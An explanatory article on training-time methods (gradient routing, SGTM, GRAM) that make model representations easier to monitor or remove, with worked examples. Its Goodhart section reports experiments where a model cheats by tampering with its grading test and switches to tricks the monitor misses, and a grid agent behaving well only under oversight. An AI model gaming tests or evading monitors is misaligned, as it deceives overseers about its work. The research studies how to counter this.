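# Intervening on activations during training to make a model's representations easier to oversee

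## Why it matters where a model stores a concept

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of layers to produce its output. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well or scores well on tasks, and nobody decides how the model should represent anything. A developer who wants to know whether a model is drawing on knowledge of poisons while it answers a question therefore has to find that concept among the thousands of numbers that every layer computes.

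In most work on this problem, researchers search the model after training is over. Developers can instead intervene during training so that a chosen concept ends up in a known place, where a monitor can read it or an engineer can switch it off. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much easier it makes oversight, how much ordinary ability the model loses, and whether the concept stays there when training continues.

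### Activations and concept directions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer then computes new vectors from the old ones. The vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input is its activation there. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

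$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + f(h_{\text{old}})$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $f$ is what the layer computes from it, with some input from other tokens. Because each layer adds to the stream, what it writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

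In the forward pass, a model computes an output from its input. During training, the training program then compares that output with the desired one and computes a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the output was. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every activation and weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation of 2. If the gradient for their product is 3, the gradient for the weight is 3 × 2 = 6, and with a step size of 0.01 the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.44. If a developer replaces the 3 with a 0 during the backward pass, the weight's gradient is also 0, so this example leaves the weight at 0.5.

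Now imagine a layer whose activation has only two numbers. Three requests about poisons produce (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), and three requests about other things produce (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 1), the difference of means:

$$d = \text{mean}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ without it})$$

This is the simplest way to find a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which activations change when a concept is present. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes scoring a new input by projecting its activation onto this direction. A higher score means the input shows the concept more strongly. In the example, this means multiplying the first number by 3 and the second by 1, then adding the results. The poison requests score 10, 16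 and 16, and the others score 3, 2 and 7.

Whether concepts lie along directions is an empirical question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, separates a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form, that some concepts lie along directions, has a good deal of support, but the strong form, that all of them do, is false for some models.

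### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations by a weighted sum. To fit one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and an offset $b$ until

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

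comes as close as possible to 1 for inputs with the concept and to 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the two-number layer, $w$ = (3, 1) and $b$ = −8.5 put all six requests on the right side of one half.

The usual score for a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. The six requests form nine pairs of a positive and a negative, and the probe ranks all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. If we add a harmless question about spraying roses, with activation (4, 0), the probe gives it a score of 12, above the weakest poison request and below the other two. The probe then ranks eleven of the twelve pairs correctly, and its AUROC falls to 0.92. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare the concept is in real use, so a monitor with a high AUROC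 can still raise mostly false alarms.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.940 and difference of means 0.942, but a classifier that only counted the words in the text, with no access to activations, reached 0.914. Most of what a probe detects on that benchmark can therefore be detected from vocabulary, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that the probe has found anything more.

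A probe is fitted to a particular model's activations, and further training shifts those activations. Researchers can measure the effect with an original probe, which was fitted before that training and is reused unchanged, or a refitted probe, which is fitted afresh on the trained model. Suppose further training moves the average activation for poison requests from (4, 2) to (0, 4) and leaves the other average at (1, 1). The original probe's weights, (3, 1), now give both averages a score of 4, so the monitor no longer separates them. A probe refitted along the new difference of means, (−1, 3), scores the poison average 12 and the other 2.

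If the original probe fails but a refitted one works, the concept has moved and the model still represents it. If the refitted probe also fails, no weighted sum of that layer's activations recovers the concept, though another kind of detector or a probe at another layer might. Monitorability is therefore always relative to a stated detector. The original probe is a better test of whether a deployed monitor still works, while the refitted probe is a better test of what the model represents. Refitting requires fresh labelled examples from the trained model, which may be hard to get for a concept such as deception.

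### What a search of the finished model can miss

The same geometry causes trouble with no further training at all. Suppose the model had always represented poison requests in two ways: those in ordinary prose average (4, 2), and those written as computer code average (0, 4). A researcher who collected only prose would find the direction (3, 1) and might try to suppress the concept by projecting that direction out, which means subtracting from each activation its component along $d$:

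$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

This works as intended for prose. The averages with and without the concept both move to (−0.2, 0.6), so every test on prose would find no trace of the concept. But the code average moves to (−1.2, 3.6), which is as far from the harmless average as before.

The opposite difficulty is that one direction may serve several concepts. If gardening shifts activations by (2, 2), then projecting out (3, 1) to remove the poisons also shrinks the gardening shift from a length of 2.8 to 1.3, so the model loses more than half of its signal for gardening. One reason to expect such overlap is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, so a third concept's direction must overlap with at least one of them. This does little harm as long as the three concepts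 rarely occur together.

Trained models show signs of the first problem in particular. In the experiments of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), projecting out one fitted concept direction removed an average of 66.3% of the separation between inputs with and without the concept. Random directions removed almost nothing, so the fitted directions carried the concept, but about a third of the separation survived. In Gemma-2-2B, the projection removed essentially no decodable information, which the paper attributes to a poor estimate of the direction from 250 examples. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for questions about made-up entities such as the country "Norlandia", one from activations and the other from the model's output vocabulary. Both separated fake from real almost perfectly, yet their directions were about 83° apart. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025)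 reports that refusal of requests spans a whole cone of directions. Concepts may also lie on curved surfaces, and *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, includes methods that look for them.

Probing also has a limit that better geometry would not remove. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it finds only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label. Finding five directions for a concept also does not rule out a sixth.

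Nick Cammarata questions whether finished networks are so tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) offers the working hypothesis that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Readable neurons would make a concept much easier to find, but it could still be spread across many of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also find neurons more readable than earlier work assumed, but they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

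### Reading, suppressing and removing

An overseer may want to know where a model stores a concept for three purposes, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. The least demanding is to monitor whether the concept is active while the model runs. A more demanding purpose is to suppress the concept at run time by setting the relevant part of the network or its activations to zero (ablation), which the operator can undo at any moment. The most demanding is to remove the concept permanently, so that even someone who has the weights cannot easily restore it.

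A direction that detects a concept well can be poor at controlling it. In *AxBench*, linear probes scored 0.940 at detection. Wu and colleagues also added the same directions to the activations to make the concept appear in the model's text, and this method averaged 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.894 for asking in the prompt. Making a concept appear is a different task from suppressing it, but both work only if the direction affects what the model does, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

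Galeone and colleagues found that a probe separated fake entities from real ones perfectly from the fifth layer on, but the model still invented answers about the fake ones. Adding the difference-of-means direction made the model refuse less often and fabricate more, while the direction that did produce refusals was only a weak detector. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, one direction both detected the behaviour and controlled it completely. An overseer has to test each concept separately, since results vary and, they report, the angle between the detecting direction and the controlling direction does not predict the outcome.

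Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied the same gap by switching off small components inside a model. Switching off those that fed only a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Switching off those that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's components changed a quarter of next tokens. The experiment shows that a probe's score and a model's output can be changed separately, but it covers one token at a time, so it cannot rule out effects over a longer answer.

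Training can also suppress a concept without removing it. The evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study with a similar result, in which models that passed standard tests of forgetting looked different when researchers changed the questions and prompts. Showing that a concept has been removed therefore takes a harder test than showing that it has been suppressed, because someone has to try to recover it.

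### What a developer can change during training

The older way to control where a model stores a concept is the concept bottleneck model, which forces all computation through a layer of concepts that people named in advance. No information can bypass these concepts, but the model also loses any information they don't capture.

Newer methods leave most of the network unconstrained. Gradient routing controls which part of the network learns from which data by using masks, which are numbers that scale or zero the gradient on chosen examples. Auxiliary modules change the architecture by adding small blocks of neurons that a developer reserves for one category of data and can remove after training.

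Other methods change the loss. Anchoring adds a term that pulls labelled examples of a concept toward a direction chosen in advance. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, 2026) uses a related term to reserve a few coordinates of the residual stream, the fenced dimensions, for indicating which concepts are in use. Another kind of term penalizes reliance, which is a concept's influence on the model's decision, but leaves the concept readable.

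The last group of methods changes the activations themselves during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Preventative steering adds the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead projects unwanted directions out of the activations, also only during fine-tuning. Some methods belong to more than one group. For example, Ye and Cui first write the correct values directly into the fenced dimensions, and later use the loss to make the model produce those values itself.

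## Masking gradients so that chosen data trains chosen parts

Gradient routing masks gradients to limit which weights each training example can change, whereas in ordinary training any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (October 2024) and tried it on small image models, three language models and a simulated agent.

A developer could instead penalize the model whenever it shows an unwanted ability. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the paper, Turner (2024), who supervised the project, argued that this can backfire because the model may keep the ability but stop showing it in situations where the penalty applies. Turner described gradient routing this way: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

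### How the mask works

The developer starts by labelling data, which may mean labelling words, documents, images or an agent's episodes. Each label comes with a mask $m$, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in a chosen layer. The training program computes the layer's activation $h$ as usual and then replaces it with

$$h' = m \cdot h + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stopgrad}(h)$$

where the multiplication goes unit by unit. The function stopgrad returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The two terms always add up to $h$, so the mask doesn't alter the model's output. Only the first term carries a gradient, so a gradient $g$ that arrives at the layer leaves it as $m \cdot g$.

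Suppose four hidden units have activation (1, 3, 2, 5) and mask (1, 1, 0, 0). The first term is (1, 3, 0, 0), the second is (0, 0, 2, 5), and their sum is the original activation. If the gradient from the later layers is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3), only (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0) passes through the mask. If each unit has one incoming weight, which multiplies an input of 2, and the step size is 0.1, the four weights change by −0.04, 0.02, 0 and 0, even though all four units helped to produce the output. Without the mask, the last two weights would have changed by −0.08 and −0.06.

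The mask controls updates to other layers less precisely. If the four units share that input and their incoming weights all equal 1, the gradient that reaches the input is 0.8 without the mask and 0.1 with it, which changes the gradients in earlier layers. The example still updates the later-layer weights that read from units three and four, because the mask doesn't affect their gradients.

A mask entry between 0 and 1 shrinks the gradient, and a negative entry reverses it. Masking adds negligible computation, since the program only multiplies one list of numbers by another at a few layers.

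### Splitting the code for handwritten digits

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Cloud and colleagues trained one with a code of 32 numbers on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digit images. Images of the digits 0–4 could train only one half of the code, and images of 5–9 only the other half. They also added two penalties to the loss. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the numbers in the code, pushed unneeded ones towards zero, and a weaker penalty discouraged correlations between the halves.

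To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from only one half of the code. Training this decoder did not affect the code. The decoder works like a refitted probe, but it is a stricter test than a linear probe because it is a three-layer network and can recover information that no weighted sum would. The table gives its average error per pixel when its input was the half reserved for 5–9.

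| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, with a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Images of 5–9 only, no penalty or routing | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Images of 5–9 only, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder rebuilt 5–9 well and drew almost the same picture for every image of 0–4. Routing alone didn't separate the groups, and the fifth row suggests why. An autoencoder trained without 0–4 still encoded those digits well enough to rebuild them, presumably because all digits share strokes. A code that is good for one group will therefore be good for the other unless something limits how much it encodes. The last row shows that leaving out data can also produce a code that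 works for only one group, if the penalty is applied. Routing can do this within a single network that still handles all ten digits.

Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" for the network and report that other settings usually gave a measurable but less striking split. They also split an image classifier's representation between two groups of 50 classes, which significantly reduced accuracy. Based on brief follow-up tests, they attributed the drop to the routing rather than the penalty.

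### One coordinate for California

The next experiment tied a topic to a known coordinate in a language model's residual stream. Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on educational web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they masked the gradient on every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, from layer 6 to layer 18. In those layers, the model could get better at predicting the word only by writing to that coordinate.

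They then ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector lined up with the coordinate. "California" came first, followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. The top 300 also include unrelated words such as "timeout" and "villain". Adding −30 to the coordinate after layer 10 steered the model towards writing about California. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, and the fifth is about the vagus nerve. None of the five unsteered samples mentions California.

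An overseer of this model would know where to look for the topic without searching. But the experiment tested steering and did not measure how well the coordinate detects California in a text. Wu and colleagues found in their benchmark that a direction can be good at one and poor at the other. The experiment also reserved a coordinate for only one word, and Cloud and colleagues suspect that simply doing this for large numbers of concepts would lead to high training loss.

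### Expand, Route, Ablate

Their most extensive experiments are about removal. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories. A fifth of the stories contained a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", and the aim was a model that predicts those stories badly and all others well. The method has three steps:

1. Expand: before training, add 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
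2. Route: train from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the tree stories, shrink or reverse the gradient to the original neurons in those layers, and let the added neurons learn normally. The word "tree" gets the strongest mask, −0.75 on the original neurons. "The" gets practically none, and "bird", which is more common in tree stories, falls in between.
3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune on 64 stories without trees to repair the damage. This usually takes two steps or fewer.

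Cloud and colleagues measured how much the loss on tree stories rose, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 tree stories. They compared the method with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled tree stories, and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its activations on the unwanted text. They also varied how many tree stories were labelled and treated the rest as ordinary stories.

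The Expand, Route, Ablate method beat every other method, including data filtering, on both measures when some labels were missing. With all labels present, RMU raised loss the most, but retraining undid most of the rise, and data filtering resisted retraining best. A control model had the same added neurons, deletion and fine-tuning but no routing. Deleting its added neurons barely changed it, so routing had put something important in the neurons deleted from the routed model.

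The method's weakness is that it also made the model worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to how much text had been routed. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, one ablated model continued that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". The general damage complicates the comparison with other methods, because a model that is worse at everything will have a higher loss on tree stories too. With all labels present, the method had a higher loss than RMU after retraining, but the two were level once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage.

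*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the harm to general learning by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. It compares the two methods on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. With the original method, the model's losses at the end of training were about the same as those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through its training. Masking weight gradients set back general knowledge by the equivalent of roughly 5% of training compute. Shilov and colleagues attribute the original method's worse results to the side effects in the four-unit example. Masking activation gradients distorts the gradients of earlier layers and still lets the data update the weights that read from the masked units. The original method also left whole layers unmasked. As a result, it disturbed ordinary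 learning more and confined the target knowledge less.

### Removing virology

Cloud and colleagues then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and some specialist virology text. They routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA", "COVID" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training.

The deletion alone was not selective, since it raised loss by 1.69 on virology and by 1.94 on general web text. They therefore fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps. To test whether the virology knowledge would return, they then retrained the model for 20 steps on two virology examples and kept the best result. Loss was still 0.182 above its original value on virology, but only 0.032 above it on general text. These increases mean that the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability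 on virology and 3% less on general text.

When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, the virology gap was still 0.171, so the effect went well beyond a reluctance to produce those words. However, they retrained the model on general text for 32 steps of 128 passages each, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples, so some of the gap may come from the weaker retraining. Anyone seriously trying to restore the knowledge would also use more than two examples. The result is decent evidence that the deletion removed more virology than general knowledge, but weak evidence that the virology knowledge would be hard to restore.

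### Overseeing an agent with few labels

In the last experiment, the developers can only sometimes check an agent's behaviour. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either one or after 32 steps. The developers want it to go to the diamond. At the start of each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square are each randomly placed under oversight or left without it, and the developers learn what the agent reached only if that square is under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well there and badly elsewhere.

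Cloud and colleagues built the agent from two expert subnetworks and a gate that decides how much each one contributes. The agent earned the same reward for reaching a diamond or a ghost. When it reached a diamond under oversight, the mask let only the diamond expert learn, and an extra loss term trained the gate to give that expert more weight. The ghost expert was trained in the same way when the agent reached a ghost under oversight. In all other episodes, the whole network learned normally. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert controlled the agent.

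With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much, and even 1% gave useful results. One alternative lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained a point for reaching any other target. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to ghosts without oversight whenever they were closer than the diamond. Another discarded the episodes without labels. Below 40% oversight, it never learned the best route to the diamond, however long it trained.

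The routed agent's performance was limited, however, because its diamond expert had learned to seek diamonds but not to avoid ghosts, so it walked straight onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path. A comparison agent that trained on fewer episodes but with every outcome visible learned more slowly and ended with a higher score, by about 0.2 on a scale where an immediate diamond is worth 1. The masks also did not keep the two behaviours apart without the gate. When Cloud and colleagues replaced the gate with a fixed equal mix of the two experts, routing caused some specialization early on, but on average this faded as training continued.

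### Absorption, or why partial labels can be enough

In all the experiments after the digits, the labels covered only some of the relevant data, yet ablation or steering also affected the model's behaviour on the rest. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, the tendency of the part that learns from labelled examples of a concept to also learn from unlabelled ones. Labelled examples first create features in the reserved part. Those features are also active on unlabelled examples, where they reduce the prediction error and so leave less for the rest of the network to learn.

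For example, suppose a prediction is $u + v$, where $u$ comes from the reserved part and $v$ from everything else, and the correct value is 1. Labelled examples train only $u$, raising it to 0.9 while $v$ stays at 0. This leaves an error of 0.1 for the unlabelled examples to correct. If they raise both terms equally, $u$ ends at 0.95 and $v$ at 0.05, so ablating the reserved part reduces the prediction from 1 to 0.05.

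This only works if the reserved part takes part in the forward pass on unlabelled examples. The children's-stories experiment included an older design, DEMix, in which labelled tree stories use one set of neurons and all other stories use another. The error on unlabelled tree stories is therefore 1, and the ordinary neurons have to learn everything. Ablating the tree neurons removed nothing unless every tree story was labelled. Data filtering has the same problem, because tree stories that the filter misses can train the whole network.

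Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with a small part reserved for Spanish, and then measured the gradients from new text without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were larger in the reserved part for Spanish text and in the rest of the model for English text. In another run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they ablated the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. These models used the later weight masks, so the results are weak evidence of how much the original activation masks would let through. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that their removable modules were far more robust to missing labels than data filtering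 was.

The rest of the network learned very little Spanish, yet Spanish text produced gradients there almost as large as those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but leave the question to future work. So there is good evidence that partial labels can be enough, but less evidence that absorption is the reason.

### Does routing escape Goodhart's law?

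Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The grid agent that lost points for ghosts under oversight is an example, because the penalty covered only the ghosts that the developers could see, and training favoured the ones they couldn't. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing avoids the problem because the labels affect only which parts of the network learn, not what it gets rewarded for. A behaviour that the labels miss gets no more reward than one they catch, so the reward does not favour it.

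Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this argument in a harder setting, with language models. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and added two sets of new neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the test that graded it. A monitor caught one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes, but missed the others.

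When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using the trick that the monitor flagged and instead deleted a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers, which the monitor never detected. With routing, the model used the flagged trick in up to 38% of its answers during training. After they deleted the reserved neurons, it cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before training, and it solved more puzzles honestly than before. When they deleted the same neurons without having routed anything to them, it still cheated in roughly 22%.

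This supports the argument, but only for masks that do not act as a penalty. Blocking flagged answers from half of the new neurons would weaken the training signal from flagged cheating, which would favor unflagged cheating, so Ward and colleagues doubled the gradient to the other half. The negative masks in Expand, Route, Ablate fit the argument less well, because they reverse the gradient and train the original neurons to get worse at predicting "tree". Cloud and colleagues speculate about a "tug of war" in which the original neurons push the routed words down and the added ones push them up. If so, deleting the added neurons would leave a model that suppresses the routed words rather than one that has lost the ability to predict them. Their preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Suppression should have hurt the routed words most, but their model did better on those words than a model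 that had never seen a tree story, and worse on the words they had not routed. Still, the claim that routing leaves the training objective unchanged doesn't strictly hold for that experiment.

Even a mask with no penalty cannot guarantee that a concept stays in its region, because the ordinary data may require the same concept, as with the strokes that digits share. General biology contains much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a model can learn that knowledge from text that nobody would route. Cloud and colleagues therefore distinguish a capability from a disposition to use it. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so routing examples of attacks is unlikely to confine the skills, though it might confine the tendency to attack. But if developers ablate only the disposition, further training could bring it back, and the rest of the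 network must take over in situations the deleted part used to handle.

The order of the examples may matter too. In the sum above, if the unlabelled examples came first, they would raise $u$ and $v$ to 0.5 each. No error would remain, so the labelled examples that followed would leave $v$ at 0.5, and half of the concept would survive ablation. The method may also fail if the labelled examples are too unlike the unlabelled ones. Ward and colleagues list this as a possible failure, in which what the reserved neurons learn from detected cheating does not carry over to undetected cheating, so the other neurons learn the undetected cheating.

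How much this undermines their main result depends on why routing worked there, and they offer two explanations besides absorption. The first is that a model already cheating in the flagged way gains little by finding another way, which fits the fact that the unflagged tricks never took hold during training. The second is that the reserved neurons may already have made all cheating likely, so the model had little left to learn from an undetected case. The first explanation would be less reassuring, because routing would then give no protection if a model happened to find an unflagged trick first.

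This cannot be the full explanation, since in some of their smaller experiments the model kept using undetected tricks throughout training and routing still worked. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming transcripts, which gave the model no chance to explore, and labelled only a fifth of the transcripts that contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. They ran each method only once in that experiment, and without such a prompt, models trained with most methods, routed or not, rarely cheated. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests on small models they did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

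Leaving the reward unchanged also lets the model keep practising the unwanted behaviour, and the routed models often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty. In one small sorting environment, the model tried to cheat on every prompt, including those where cheating earned no reward. It never produced the correct behaviour, so training could not reinforce it, and training with a reward penalty worked slightly better.

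## Removable modules for chosen knowledge in larger models

Cloud and colleagues' original method made language models worse at ordinary text, and their language-model experiments removed only one category of knowledge at a time. Two later methods address these problems. Shilov and colleagues published Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in December 2025, which changes what the mask acts on. Roland and colleagues published Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) in July 2026, which give each of several categories its own small block of neurons that an operator can switch on or off after training.

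### How Selective Gradient Masking divides a network

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. In every layer, SGTM reserves 64 neurons and one of 32 attention heads for knowledge the developer may want to remove. In the largest model Shilov and colleagues trained, the reserved neurons are about 1.6% of the 4,096 in each layer. The reserved weights include those that carry the output of these heads and neurons back to the residual stream.

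The training program sorts text into three groups:

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |

The third group trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so ablating that part does less damage. The unlabelled group is usually the largest. It includes any text on the target topic that the labels miss. This text can train any weight, so the method depends on absorption to draw that knowledge into the reserved part.

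For labelled text, the program computes every gradient as usual and discards the ones for ordinary weights just before the update. This avoids both side effects of the original mask. In the earlier four-unit example, the gradient that reaches the input stays at 0.8, and the weights that read from units three and four don't change.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide a chosen share of the labels. An ablated model might retain knowledge of Spanish but assign almost no probability to any Spanish word, which would make its loss misleadingly high. To account for this, they fitted a correction to each model's output before comparing losses, with one adjustable number per vocabulary token.

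When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish text, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter and better than a filter that missed the same 1%. The SGTM model was slightly worse at English. Its final English loss was about what the model trained with the imperfect filter had reached after 80% of its training.

They then varied how many Spanish stories were left unlabelled and how many English stories were wrongly labelled as Spanish. Filtering was as effective as SGTM at removing knowledge of Spanish only when every Spanish story was correctly labelled, and SGTM's advantage was largest when between 40% and 80% were. SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering across most of the range, and the gap was widest when the labels were good. A developer who has near-perfect labels and only wants to remove the knowledge therefore has little reason to prefer SGTM.

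The leak of unlabelled Spanish into the rest of the network was below 1% in the test described earlier. It stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, compared with 100% by definition for a filter. The leak also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all these models are tiny by current standards.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

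Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on Wikipedia, using real text with real labelling errors. Biology, the target topic, made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token training data. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned one topic to each article, so biology in an article about medicine or a famous scientist went unlabelled. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment.

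They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model, trained on everything, would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
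| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because more general text replaced the articles they dropped. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it also removed far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. When Shilov and colleagues compared the methods at equal loss on those neighbouring subjects, SGTM still had the higher biology loss. Repeating the experiment with military history and warfare as the target gave a similar pattern.

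Shilov and colleagues checked the loss on individual tokens and found moderate increases spread across biology text. This suggests that the high average loss came from a general loss of knowledge rather than from a few tokens that the model had become extremely bad at predicting.

To test how hard the biology knowledge was to restore, they then retrained all of each model's weights on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss fell to that of the ordinary model. This took 350 steps after SGTM or the strict filter, 325 after the weak filter, and only 50 after RMU, which corrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted text.

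Each step contained 260,000 biology tokens, so 350 steps contained about 92 million, two thirds as many as the original training set. Someone who wanted to restore the knowledge would therefore have to teach the model much of it again, whereas RMU left most of it in the model.

SGTM's model was slightly worse in general, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM's. SGTM took about as many steps to relearn as the weak filter, so general weakness doesn't explain the result. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that training had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

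These results are for the ablated model. A developer who wants to offer the knowledge to trusted users also needs the intact model to be good at biology, and it wasn't. Its biology penalty was 85% before ablation, presumably because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. With more reserved neurons and fewer masked weights, the penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% after it, so ablation made the model much worse at biology, though the removal was weaker than with a filter.

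### Separate modules for several topics

GRAM aims for a model that is useful with its modules on or off. Roland and colleagues keep the usual block of neurons in each layer, which they call the core, and add a smaller block beside it for each category. The layer adds up the outputs of the blocks that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the blocks, $E_1$ is the core block, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The same setting applies in every layer. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters across all 24 layers.

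GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, but it has no learned router, the small network that selects which blocks process each token in those models. Instead, the label on the text determines which module is on during training, and the operator chooses afterwards. A learned router might send virology text to any block, and a developer would have to find out which one.

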